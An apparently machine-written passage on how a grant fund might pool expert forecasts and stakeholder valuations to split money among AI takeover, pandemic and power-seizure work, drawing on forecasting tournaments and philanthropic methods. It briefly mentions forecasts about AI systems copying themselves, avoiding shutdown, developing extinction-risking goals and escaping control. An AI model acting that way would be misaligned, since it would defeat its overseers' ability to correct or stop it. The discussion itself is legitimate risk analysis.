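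When forecasters have independent evidence, the right answer can lie outside the range of their forecasts. Suppose two experts both start at 50% and each move to 25% on separate evidence. Each has evidence that cuts the odds to a third, so their combined forecast should be 10%. If they had both started at 10% and moved up to 25%, it should be 50%. Extremising would lower the 25% in both cases, which would be wrong in the second. The example fund should be wary of extremising because a panel that starts from the view that takeovers never happen and ends up at 0.5% has moved up, so pushing its forecast back down would be a mistake.

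### How the rules have performed

In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared pooling rules on forecasts that about 1,300 people had made on 69 geopolitical questions. The extremised geometric mean of odds was the most accurate, and the geometric mean without extremising beat both the arithmetic mean and the median.

A forecaster who posts as SimonM later ran a similar comparison on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. He used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The right-hand column of the table gives recent forecasts more weight.

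| Rule | Equal weights | More weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |

The choice of weights mattered about twice as much as the choice of rule. Extremising barely changed the Brier score here and worsened results on a second measure that penalises confident mistakes more heavily. SimonM thought extremising had helped earlier because Metaculus users were underconfident then, and that they had since improved.

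This evidence has a serious gap for the example fund because SimonM's calculation covered only forecasts between 1% and 99%, which excludes Panel 2's 0.5%. Distinguishing a 2.31% forecast from a 5.25% one also takes a great many resolved questions, and nobody has hundreds of those about AI takeovers.

### Whose forecasts to trust

If weights matter more than the pooling rule, a fund needs a way to decide whose forecasts deserve more weight. The best-known attempt to compare forecasters on these threats is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI and pandemics, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years.

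Experts and superforecasters first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups. The organisers then merged the groups, and everyone could revise their forecasts after another round of debate. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), and they could earn money for accuracy and for persuading others.

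Few participants changed their minds. The median expert gave a 6% probability of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The groups disagreed most about AI. But even the superforecasters thought AI was more likely to cause extinction (0.38%) than nuclear war (0.074%) or engineered pathogens (0.01%), so a funder who only wanted to know which of these threats was most likely to do so would have got the same answer from both groups.

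The experts may not have been typical of their fields. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that experts willing to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers are probably more open to unusual ideas than their colleagues.

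The wording of a question can also greatly change people's estimates of very small probabilities. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, but a reader replied that this left open how much smaller. A fund could easily ask half of each panel for percentages and half for odds.

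By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions had known answers. On these, experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's forecasts.

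Experts did better on the AI questions, though both groups underestimated progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
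| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four outcomes reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than most people expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Multiplying the four ratios together gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, but that figure would be right only if the outcomes were independent.

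They also provide little evidence about takeover. The institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views of long-term risks. Someone can be right about how quickly AI will learn mathematics but wrong about whether it will escape human control. And if nothing terrible happens by 2030, that will barely help to decide between a forecast of 10% by 2100 and one of 0.5%. Short-range accuracy is a much better reason to trust a forecaster on how soon dangerous abilities will arrive than on what happens after that.

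In the same post, the institute announced a panel of experts whose predictions about AI progress it would track over time. The panel will produce many more resolved questions about AI's abilities, but it can't produce any about extinction.

### Why the two camps did not converge

The institute also tried to find out why people disagreed. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe covered extinction and a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years.

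In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median worried participant's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the median sceptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even some of that movement had little to do with the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to pay more attention to AI risk.

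Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the years up to 2030 don't explain much of it either.

One of the best cruxes was whether an outside evaluator would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or roughly 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

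Expectations about the more distant future mattered more. Both groups gave roughly a 90% probability that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But they disagreed about how long AI would take to far surpass humans in every relevant domain, and about how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction.

The deeper disagreements were about how the world works. Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. The two groups' forecasts were much closer for a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future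 by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

A funder should therefore check the date in a forecasting question before treating someone as a sceptic. If the example fund's panels had forecast takeover over a thousand years instead of a few decades, the twentyfold gap between them might have been much smaller.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest another explanation for the tournament's results. Participants may have looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, especially on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and they overestimated how worried other participants were. This is a reason to give the highest forecasts somewhat less weight, but it doesn't show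 that the sceptics are right, since they hardly changed their forecasts either.

Such stubbornness is common, though not universal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported that they hadn't, and most of the others said it was complicated.

The choice of pooling rule also depends on why the camps disagree. If Panel 1 and Panel 2 differ because they hold rival views of how the world works, and at most one view is roughly right, their forecasts are more like competing models than partial readings of the same evidence. That favours the arithmetic mean, and so alignment work, even though the geometric mean has a better record on ordinary questions. But the fund's answer then depends on treating the panels as equally credible, and the tournament provides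 little basis for any particular weights.

### Forecasts with and without a grant

A better estimate of *p* still leaves the fund without *s*, the share of the probability that a grant removes. In a 2026 study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend tying forecasts to decisions by asking conditional questions. (Language models wrote most of the study's first draft, which its human authors then checked and revised.)

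A conditional forecast is the probability of one event if another happens. With two of them, a fund can calculate *s*:

*s = (p without the grant − p with the grant) / p without the grant*

The Delphi experts made conditional forecasts when they estimated harm with and without mitigations, but one grant has a far smaller effect. The example fund assumes that $10m removes 1% of the probability of takeover. If the fund starts from the pooled forecast of 5.25%, spending $10m lowers that probability to about 5.20%. Nobody can sense that difference, and most forecasters would round both numbers to 5%.

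One way around this is to forecast an earlier outcome that a grant could noticeably change. In August 2026, FutureSearch, a company that makes an AI forecasting tool, published a test of this idea on 18 AI safety proposals that were open to donations on 31 July. The tool ran an average of 78 searches per proposal and estimated each one's probability of success if a donor gave nothing, part of the requested amount or all of it. The post's author disclosed working for the company, which had an interest in showing that the tool was useful.

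The author chose "uptake" as the measure of success, asking whether a named outside organisation or person would take a costly, publicly documented action by the end of 2028 that relied on the project's work from after 1 August 2026. The criteria for uptake differed by proposal. The table gives seven of the 18, with grant sizes in brackets.

| Organisation | Outcome by the end of 2028 | No grant | Partial grant | Full grant |
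|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 members of parliament from G7 countries other than the US back its campaign statements | 39% | 54% ($250k) | 70% ($1m) |
| Apart Research | Two outside safety groups build on or cite its new research | 37% | 47% ($200k) | 59% ($820k) |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups adopt two of its outputs | 16% | 20% ($20k) | 26% ($50k) |
| Transluce | Two leading AI companies or safety institutes document its tools in official tests | 21% | 25% ($500k) | 31% ($1.96m) |
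| Forethought | Two official policy documents use its new research as a basis for action | 12% | 15% ($500k) | 21% ($2.9m) |
| Timaeus | Two outside safety groups use or extend its methods | 46% | 47% ($150k) | 49% ($589k) |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Two official proceedings cite journalism that it supported | 78% | 79% ($50k) | 81% ($171k) |

Tarbell's outcome is the most likely in the table, but a full grant adds only three points to its likelihood because the organisation already has a large budget. A donor who picked the project most likely to succeed would choose Tarbell, even though their grant would probably make more difference elsewhere.

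The forecasts also show diminishing returns. ControlAI's first $250,000 adds 15 points, and the next $750,000 adds about the same. Ranking the proposals by points gained per dollar changes the order a lot. ControlAI gains the most points of all 18 proposals, but AI Safety Camp gains ten points for $50,000, more than six times as much per dollar. Two adopted outputs and 250 politicians' signatures are very different achievements, so funders shouldn't allocate money by that ratio alone.

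Any difference between the two forecasts has to come from the grant's effect on the project. Donors usually fund projects that look promising, so learning that a project got the money would make most people expect it to succeed, even if the money made no difference. Forecasters therefore have to compare what would happen if the same project did or didn't receive the donation. A project that one donor declines may still get money from others. Timaeus, for example, has merged into a new organisation with large institutional funders, so another donation would change little.

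The tool's explanations suggest that many of the low numbers reflect the strict definition of uptake. For example, AI companies may already use Transluce's tools privately, but they rarely name such tools in public. The AI Futures Project, another of the 18, is best known for two reports published before the cutoff, so later citations of them don't count. A group whose work is influential but seldom credited will look worse on this measure than a group that collects signatures.

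The author also acknowledged that the tool didn't contact applicants, that its explanations may contain errors, and that it paid little attention to warning signs about an organisation unless they affected the outcome. The author left out projects that the measure didn't suit, such as a community workspace and a show that raises awareness of AI risk. A fund that relied on this method would need another way to judge such projects.

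It will be hard to tell how accurate the forecasts were. By the end of 2028, each project will have received only one amount of money, so funders can check only the forecast for that amount. A large funder could test the method by choosing at random which of several similar proposals to fund, then comparing the difference in uptake between funded and unfunded projects with the forecast difference.

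Even with accurate forecasts of uptake, a fund would still have to estimate how much uptake reduces the threat. Suppose the example fund considers a $1m grant that raises the probability of uptake by 31 points, as ControlAI's does. At the fund's assumed rate, $1m should lower the probability of takeover by 0.00525 percentage points. To match that, uptake itself would have to lower it by about 0.017 points (0.00525 / 0.31), from 5.25% to 5.233%. Staff can at least discuss whether 250 politicians' signatures would lower it that much, which is a more specific question than whether the fund's original *s* is right.

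### Step-by-step risk models

A fund can also build its estimate of *s* from the steps that lead to a disaster. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a risk as the product of how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, how likely the whole sequence is to succeed, and how much harm follows. They first estimate these numbers for attackers who use little or no AI. Experts then estimate how each would change if an AI system reached a given score on a test of dangerous abilities.

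The experts give a best guess and a range for each number. A computer then repeatedly draws random values from these ranges and combines them to produce a range for the total risk, a method known as Monte Carlo simulation. The result might be that AI systems above a certain test score are 90% likely to cause more than $1bn of expected damage a year.

With invented numbers, a simple version for the example fund's pandemic threat could look like this:

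| Step | With little or no AI | With AI | With AI and a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody makes a serious attempt | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| They obtain a dangerous pathogen | 20% | 60% | 54% |
| The release starts a pandemic | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| All three | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2.7% |

The safeguard lowers the probability of one step from 60% to 54%, which cuts the total risk by a tenth, so *s* is 10%. Evidence about that step is easier to find than evidence about the pandemic as a whole. Researchers could test, for example, how often volunteers get past a company's checks on a harmless order.

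Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. People who manage to obtain a dangerous pathogen are probably more competent than the average person who tries, so they may be better at releasing it too. If experts have the average attacker in mind at every step, the total will be too low.

Murray and colleagues have mainly tested their method on cyberattacks, where the harm is easy to express in dollars. They don't claim that it works for diffuse risks such as job market disruption. They also note that there is little data on real harm caused by AI to check the results against. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports no agreement on the best current methods. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but AI systems have such varied uses that nobody can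 do the same for them. Bayesian networks, which show how the probability of each step depends on the others, can handle the problem of competent attackers, but they need many more estimates from experts.

A list of threats can be incomplete. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) suggests that one team should write detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes, and that insurance underwriters should separately estimate how likely and how costly each would be. US insurers already do something similar for terrorism. A government survey asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The example fund currently covers only three threats and would give nothing to work on a fourth, however likely it was. It could use the same approach to look for threats it has missed.

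## Putting everything on one scale and funding the highest expected value

A fund that has pooled its forecasts can also pool its stakeholders' valuations. It settles on one probability for each threat and one weight for each outcome, multiplies them, and gives each dollar to the programme where it removes the most expected harm. Each extra dollar usually does less good as a programme grows, so at some point another programme becomes the better choice. The fund has divided its money well when the last dollar given to each programme it supports does the same amount of good, which economists call equalising marginal value.

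### The case for a single scale

Every choice between two grants implies a judgement about how bad the outcomes they affect are relative to each other. Suppose one grant officer at the example fund spends $1m on an alignment project that lowers the probability of takeover by 0.010 percentage points, and turns down a pandemic project that would have lowered the probability of a pandemic by 0.030 points. That choice only makes sense if a takeover is at least three times as bad as a pandemic. A colleague spends $1m on a pandemic project that lowers the probability of a pandemic by 0.020 points, and turns down an alignment project that would have lowered the probability of takeover by 0.015 points. That choice only makes sense if a takeover is at most 1.33 times as bad as a pandemic.

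Each officer could defend their own choice, but together they wasted money. If each had chosen the other project, the fund would have spent the same $2m but lowered the probability of takeover by 0.015 points instead of 0.010, and the probability of a pandemic by 0.030 points instead of 0.020. X and Y would both prefer that, even though they disagree about how bad a pandemic is.

Economists call a change that benefits some people and harms nobody a Pareto improvement. The researcher Nuño Sempere argues in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that funders miss such improvements when they never compare causes directly, for example because they give each cause a fixed budget. He proposes estimating what progress in each area is worth relative to the others, then equalising marginal value across areas and years. He thought better estimates would cost Open Philanthropy less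 than $10m, a small sum for a foundation with tens of billions.

Explicit numbers are also easier to correct than a verbal judgement that a grant looks promising. *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022) gives a quick estimate for GovAI, a group that studies the governance of AI. Sempere assumes a 12% chance of AGI before 2030, a 30% chance that it is built in Britain if so, and a 90% chance that the company DeepMind builds it in that case. He also assumes that GovAI's work would then raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. He concludes that GovAI lowers existential risk by about 0.081 percentage points, but multiplying his numbers gives 0.16. He seems to have included the 50% as an extra factor. Readers can find this error by redoing the multiplication, and those who doubt the five-point gain can substitute their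 own figure.

The same experiment shows how unreliable such numbers can be. Six researchers estimated the relative value of Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants. Most of the researchers used two methods, comparing pairs of grants and building a tree of comparisons with a few reference grants. In many cases, the two methods gave the same person 90% ranges for a grant that didn't overlap. The researchers mostly agreed after an hour's discussion, but Sempere notes that this could be due to either social pressure or shared knowledge. He also concedes that estimation is still very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future, so a fund can make consistent decisions that are still badly wrong.

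Coefficient Giving has used this approach in global health, where it gives large sums through GiveWell, a charity evaluator that mostly recommends health programmes in poor countries. Its *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) gives equalising marginal returns as the main reason for the size of the 2026 commitment. Seven months later, Coefficient Giving raised that commitment to $1bn. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) argues that if the two organisations required different levels of cost-effectiveness, moving money to the one with the higher bar would do more good at no extra cost.

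To compare the bars, Coefficient Giving had to convert GiveWell's units into its own. When both organisations assessed some of Coefficient Giving's grants in 2025, Coefficient Giving's method rated them about three times as cost-effective as GiveWell's did. For a different set of grants in 2022, the ratio was 1.27. Coefficient Giving gave equal weight to both organisations' views and settled on a "fudge factor" of 1.6. Its single scale depends heavily on that judgement, even though most of these grants have results that are far easier to measure than a reduction in the risk of AI takeover.

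### Turning people's valuations into weights

GiveWell also has the best-documented method for turning several groups' valuations into one set of weights. It sets the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year at 1 and expresses everything else in that unit. In *GiveWell's 2020 moral weights*, GiveWell (2020) combined three sources to value deaths at different ages:

| Source | Share | Reason for including it |
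|---|---|---|
| Survey of about 70 large donors | 60% | GiveWell found their answers the most plausible, and they distinguished newborns from one-year-olds |
| Years of life lost | 30% | A common health measure, and a stand-in for a survey in Ghana and Kenya |
| One staff member's 2018 weights | 10% | A stand-in for staff views, since his weights were complete and near the median |

The survey in Ghana and Kenya covered about 2,000 people living in poverty, but its results jumped too much from one age to the next for GiveWell to use them directly. The donors answered only questions about age. GiveWell kept its earlier judgement that preventing a death is worth about 100 times as much as doubling someone's consumption for a year.

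The results depended heavily on whose valuations GiveWell counted. In early 2019, the staff weights were 48 for a child's death and 85 for an adult's. After the African survey, GiveWell set both at 100. The 2020 blend used 117 for a malaria death under age five and 83 for one at five or older. In under two years, the weight of a young child's death rose from just over half that of an adult's to about 1.4 times that of a death at five or older.

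Some answers are hard to average. About 38% of those surveyed in Ghana and Kenya always chose saving children's lives over cash transfers, even when the cash reached $10m, according to GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* (2025). Taking these answers literally would greatly inflate the weight on preventing deaths. The research group Rethink Priorities points out that using the median would give these respondents very little influence. A funder of AI risk work would face the same choice if some stakeholders said that nothing could make up for human extinction.

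GiveWell still used this approach when it last updated its page on moral weights in July 2025, with the weights peaking at 134 for children aged five to nine (GiveWell, 2025). But it called the approach unsatisfactory because the approach had grown out of ad hoc projects and lacked a clear rationale. GiveWell had already paid the research organisation IDinsight about $299,000 to review newer evidence and pilot better surveys. GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* offers donors a tool that shows how their own weights would change the results.

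In September 2025, GiveWell (2025) announced that it would double the weight on income for programmes meant to raise incomes, and planned to give them up to $10m in the first year. In effect, it now values a life at about 100 years of doubled consumption when it assesses health programmes and about 50 when it assesses income programmes. Sempere warns about this kind of inconsistency, but GiveWell chose it openly because some donors, staff and recipients value income more. The effect is probably small, as $10m is less than 3% of what GiveWell directed in 2024.

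The example fund can weight X and Y equally and average their scores, which gives takeover 100, a pandemic 65 and a seizure of power 40. This treats a point on X's scale as worth the same as a point on Y's, so anyone who thinks X's and Y's values share no scale will reject it. If the fund combines the forecasts using the geometric mean of odds, alignment work scores 2.31, pandemic work 1.95 and power-seizure work 2.00.

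Alignment work now ranks first, although X and Y both rank it second under this pool. X ranks power-seizure work first and Y ranks pandemic work first, and each gives the other's first choice a low score. Alignment work stays first as long as X has between 26% and 65% of the weight. If the fund uses the arithmetic mean of the forecasts instead, alignment work scores 5.25 and ranks first however X and Y are weighted.

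### Constant and diminishing returns

If every dollar given to a programme does the same amount of good, the fund should give its whole budget to the programme with the highest score, because moving even one dollar elsewhere would lower the total. *Pragmatic Bayesian diversification of giving*, a forum post, calls this the "fully concentrated" argument. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* explains that a donor who maximises expected value but is unsure which cause is best should still give everything to the one that is best on average, provided that returns don't fall.

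If the example fund gives all its money to the area with the highest expected value, a narrow lead decides the whole budget. Under the geometric pool, alignment work gets all of it because it scores 2.31 and power-seizure work scores 2.00. If the pooled probability of takeover fell from 2.31% to 1.9%, power-seizure work would get all of it instead.

Many people who favour a single scale still support spreading money, because in practice returns fall as a cause receives more funding. A reader in the forum thread *Post on maximizing EV by diversifying w declining marginal* describes a cause that starts out better than another but runs short of good projects sooner. A funder should support it until its next dollar does no more good than the other cause's first dollar, then switch. The funder can therefore end up supporting both causes without any conflict in its values.

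How far the money spreads depends on how fast returns fall. Under logarithmic returns, each doubling of a programme's budget adds the same amount of good. If *v* is the programme's score and *x* its budget:

*value = v × ln(x)*

*value of the next dollar = v / x*

If a programme's value rises with the logarithm of its budget, the next dollar does equal good everywhere when score divided by budget, *v / x*, is the same for every programme, so budgets should be proportional to scores. If value instead rises with the square root of the budget, returns fall more slowly and budgets should be proportional to the squares of the scores.

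| Returns | Pooling rule | Alignment work | Pandemic work | Power-seizure work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Either | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Square root | Geometric mean of odds | 41% | 29% | 30% |
| Square root | Arithmetic mean | 78% | 11% | 11% |
| Logarithmic | Geometric mean of odds | 37% | 31% | 32% |
| Logarithmic | Arithmetic mean | 57% | 21% | 22% |

With logarithmic returns, lowering the pooled probability of takeover to 1.9% would cut alignment work's share only from 37% to 32%, so small errors no longer matter much. But the formula also gives every programme some money because it assumes the first dollars are enormously valuable, whereas a real programme may do nothing useful until it can pay a few salaries.

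In the same thread, a reader quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as saying that, with logarithmic returns, money should roughly follow the chance that each project turns out to be the best. That can't hold in general, because a project with a 10% chance of being best may deserve more than one with a 60% chance if its success would do a hundred times as much good. The shares in the table follow expected value, which accounts for both the chance of success and the amount of good it would do.

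The best split also depends on what other funders give. Suppose the example fund has $100m and returns depend on total spending. Other funders already give $60m to alignment work and $10m to each of the other two programmes. Under the geometric pool, alignment work should get 37% of the combined $180m, or about $66m. It already has $60m, so the fund should add only about $6m, its smallest grant, even though alignment work has the highest score. The fund should give $46m to pandemic work and $48m to power-seizure work.

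Falling returns give small donors much less reason than large funders to spread their money. A $10,000 donation barely changes the marginal value of further funding for a programme that already has millions, so on this view a small donor should usually give everything to one programme.

### Setting the total from stated hazards

Similar calculations can help decide how much to spend on safety in total. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models an AI company that divides its computing power among making models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. (Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulations, and says he checked all its output.) The company initially devotes 50% to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. In the model, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates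 coding to AI that outperforms top experts. The probability of losing control of AI during that time is 75%, a figure from the AI Futures Project's worked example.

Safety research builds up knowledge, *S*, which lowers the hazard, the chance per month that catastrophe strikes if it hasn't already:

*hazard = hazard without new safety knowledge × e^(−S)*

*probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)*, where *H* is the hazard added up over the whole period

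A regulator minimises this probability but may not take away more than 11.5% of the services customers would otherwise get during those 18 months. The best plan that takes computing power only from customers, and uses more of it for safety early on, lowers the probability from 75% to 51%. If the probability starts at 25%, the plan lowers it to 14%.

The starting probability of catastrophe has little effect on the safety budget. If the safety share is held constant and the extra computing power comes from customers, the share is about 15%, up from 5%, whether the starting probability is 75% or 25%. The 11.5% cap determines that share, and Gan set the cap as a policy choice rather than deriving it from how bad a catastrophe would be.

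Whether taking computing power from customers or from capability research loses less value depends mainly on how much of capability research's share customers can use as soon as the 18 months end and research no longer needs it. If they can use all of it, they lose a lot from any delay in research, so the extra safety work should draw on customers' share. If they can use none of it, they lose little from a delay, and capability research should give up some of its share too. In the baseline, the answer changes when customers end up with 63.5% of all computing power. That threshold depends on how much a cut delays research, how much extra safety computing achieves, and how quickly customers' gains from more computing diminish.

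The fall from 75% to 51% also depends on an optimistic view of safety research. Gan assumes this research is productive enough that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. In the model, a year of safety work at the 5% share therefore cuts all later hazard by about 64%. That number plays the same role as *s* in the example fund's formula, and it also comes from judgement.

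*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates how much a planner who weighs everyone's welfare would pay to avoid an AI catastrophe. The answer is at least 10% of consumption every year, even at the 1% probability that the paper attributes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Its baseline assumes that AI would raise growth to 30% a year, that people discount the future by 3% a year, and that extra consumption matters less as people get richer. The last assumption makes safety look cheaper, because a very rich society loses little welfare by giving up a tenth of its consumption.

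The 10% is the most it would be worth paying to remove the risk completely, which is not the same as a sensible budget. In information security, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed in 2002 that under broad assumptions the best budget never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss, because the last bit of risk costs the most to remove. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this limit to controls on AI systems. If a similar limit applied to the planner's 10%, the budget would be at most 3.7% of consumption, but nobody has shown that returns on AI safety spending diminish in this way.

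### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Suppose somebody warns the example fund about a fourth threat, in which AI systems suffer on a vast scale for millions of years. The person estimates its probability at one in a million and its badness at one billion, on the scale where takeover scores 100. A programme against it would score 1,000, compared with 2.31 for alignment work. The fund would give the programme its whole budget under constant returns, and 99.4% even under logarithmic returns, which diminish as spending grows.

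If the true probability were one in a billion, the programme would score 1 and rank last. Nobody can reliably tell one in a million from one in a billion. Ezra Karger, who helped run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, said in 80,000 Hours' *#200* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". Rewording the question changed the public's estimates of extinction risk by a factor of a million, which is more than the thousandfold gap between these two probabilities.

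Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for letting such long shots dominate, and some of them, including Hayden Wilkinson, defend it. Their best argument starts with a programme that is certain to prevent a harm of 100. Most people would swap it for one with a 99% chance of preventing a harm of 1,000. They should then accept further swaps, each of which cuts the probability by 1% of its current value and multiplies the harm by ten. After 1,375 swaps in total, the probability is below one in a million and the harm is unimaginably large. Anyone who rejects the final programme must either refuse one of the swaps, although each looks like an improvement, or accept that a series of improvements can lead to a worse programme.

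Repeated bets provide another argument against fanaticism. If a bet has a 51% chance of doubling everything of value in the world and a 49% chance of destroying it, each bet raises expected value by 2%, so someone who maximises expected value will keep betting. After ten bets, expected value is 22% higher, but there is only a 0.12% chance that anything is left. Many people conclude that expected value is a poor guide when almost all of it comes from outcomes that almost certainly won't happen.

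Some defenders of expected value reply that the mistake lies in the probabilities. They argue that a claim about enormous stakes should start with a very low probability, and that if the probability falls as fast as the claimed stakes rise, exaggerating the stakes does not raise the expected value. This reply works well against made-up numbers, but less well when there are good reasons to think the stakes are large, for example because the future could contain far more people than are alive today.

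A fund could also ignore probabilities below some threshold, but the result would depend on how it divides its grants. Under the geometric pool, a $10m grant for alignment work lowers the probability of takeover by about one in 4,300, so it would count if the threshold were one in 10,000. If the fund split it into ten grants of $1m for the same work, each would lower the probability by about one in 43,000, and none would count. The fund could avoid this problem by capping the badness it assigns to any outcome, but it would then be indifferent between two catastrophes beyond the cap, even if one were a thousand times worse.

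Risk-weighted rules change how much each probability counts. In a version developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, a cautious person gives extra weight to the worse outcomes. One simple method is to square the probability of getting the better outcome, so that a 50% chance counts as 25%. A fund can apply this either to how the world turns out or to the difference its own grant makes. The table shows how this affects the value of a $10m grant for each programme under the geometric pool, treating each threat separately. Values in each row are relative to alignment work, which is set to 1.

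| Rule | Alignment work | Pandemic work | Power-seizure work | Fourth threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 433 |
| Caution about how the world turns out | 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 443 |
| Caution about the grant's own effect | 1 | 1.10 | 1.88 | 0.02 |

A funder who is cautious about what happens to the world values preventing any catastrophe more, which slightly increases the fourth threat's advantage. If the funder is instead cautious about whether the grant itself has any effect, that threat becomes almost irrelevant and work on power seizure ranks first, because a seizure of power is the most probable of the threats and a grant to prevent it is therefore most likely to make a difference.

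Only the second kind of caution solves the fund's problem, but it's hard to defend if the fund gives money to help others. The people a grant would save don't care which funder saved them. Suppose a thousand funders can each pay for a different project, and each project has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the same disaster. If they all refuse because their own grant will probably achieve nothing, together they give up a 63% chance of preventing it.

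## Separate budgets for separate worldviews

A funder that compares all grants on one scale can end up basing its whole budget on a single debatable value judgement. Coefficient Giving tries to avoid this through what it calls worldview diversification. It divides its money among several worldviews, which are sets of moral and empirical assumptions that each favour a different kind of giving. Staff then use each worldview's budget for the grants that they think do the most good by that worldview's own standards.

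### How the method developed

Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, set out the idea in 2016 by comparing help for people with help for chickens. The best charity for the global poor could save a year of human life for about $100. Campaigns against battery cages could get more than 200 hens out of them for a dollar. If that makes two years of each hen's life 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 years of hen life.

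If a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If it matters a hundredth as much, they still do 100 times as much good. If hens don't matter at all, the campaigns do no good. Very few answers make the two causes about equally good, so a funder that settles on one answer will spend nearly everything on one cause. Open Philanthropy found several answers reasonable and didn't want to do that.

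In 2018 Open Philanthropy explained how it might set the budgets. One would serve the long-term future, and the other two would fund near-term work, one for people only and one for both people and animals. A worldview would get more money if staff found it more plausible, or if much more was at stake should it be right. Suppose staff give a worldview only a 20% chance of being right, but if it is right, its best grants would do 1,000 times as much good as its rival's. Maximizing expected value would mean giving that worldview all the money. Open Philanthropy planned a compromise in which such a worldview gets extra money but never the whole budget.

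Interested staff would write down their own preferred budgets and discuss the differences, and the donors would make the final decision. The organisation expected to spend at least half of all its money on the long-term future and about 10% on straightforward help for people in need. It also expected to spend at least $50m a year on scientific research and another $50m on policy, partly for practical reasons such as attracting good scientific advisers.

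Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, its current statement of the method, describes four worldviews:

| Worldview | What it emphasises |
|---|---|
| Global Health and Wellbeing | Evidence and measurable gains, often for the world's poorest people |
| Global Catastrophic Risk | Preventing unlikely events that could do extraordinary harm or permanently limit humanity's potential |
| Scientific and Technological Progress | Improvements in discovery and innovation that build on each other |
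| Animal-Inclusive | Moral concern for animals as well as people |

The organisation says it has no precise formula for balancing worldviews. It also thinks small donors, and donors who are confident in one worldview, can reasonably stay within a single area.

### The arguments for separate budgets

Of its arguments for separate budgets, Coefficient Giving finds the philosophical one most compelling. When people disagree about values, there may be no neutral way to decide who is right, and there may be no shared scale for comparing worldviews.

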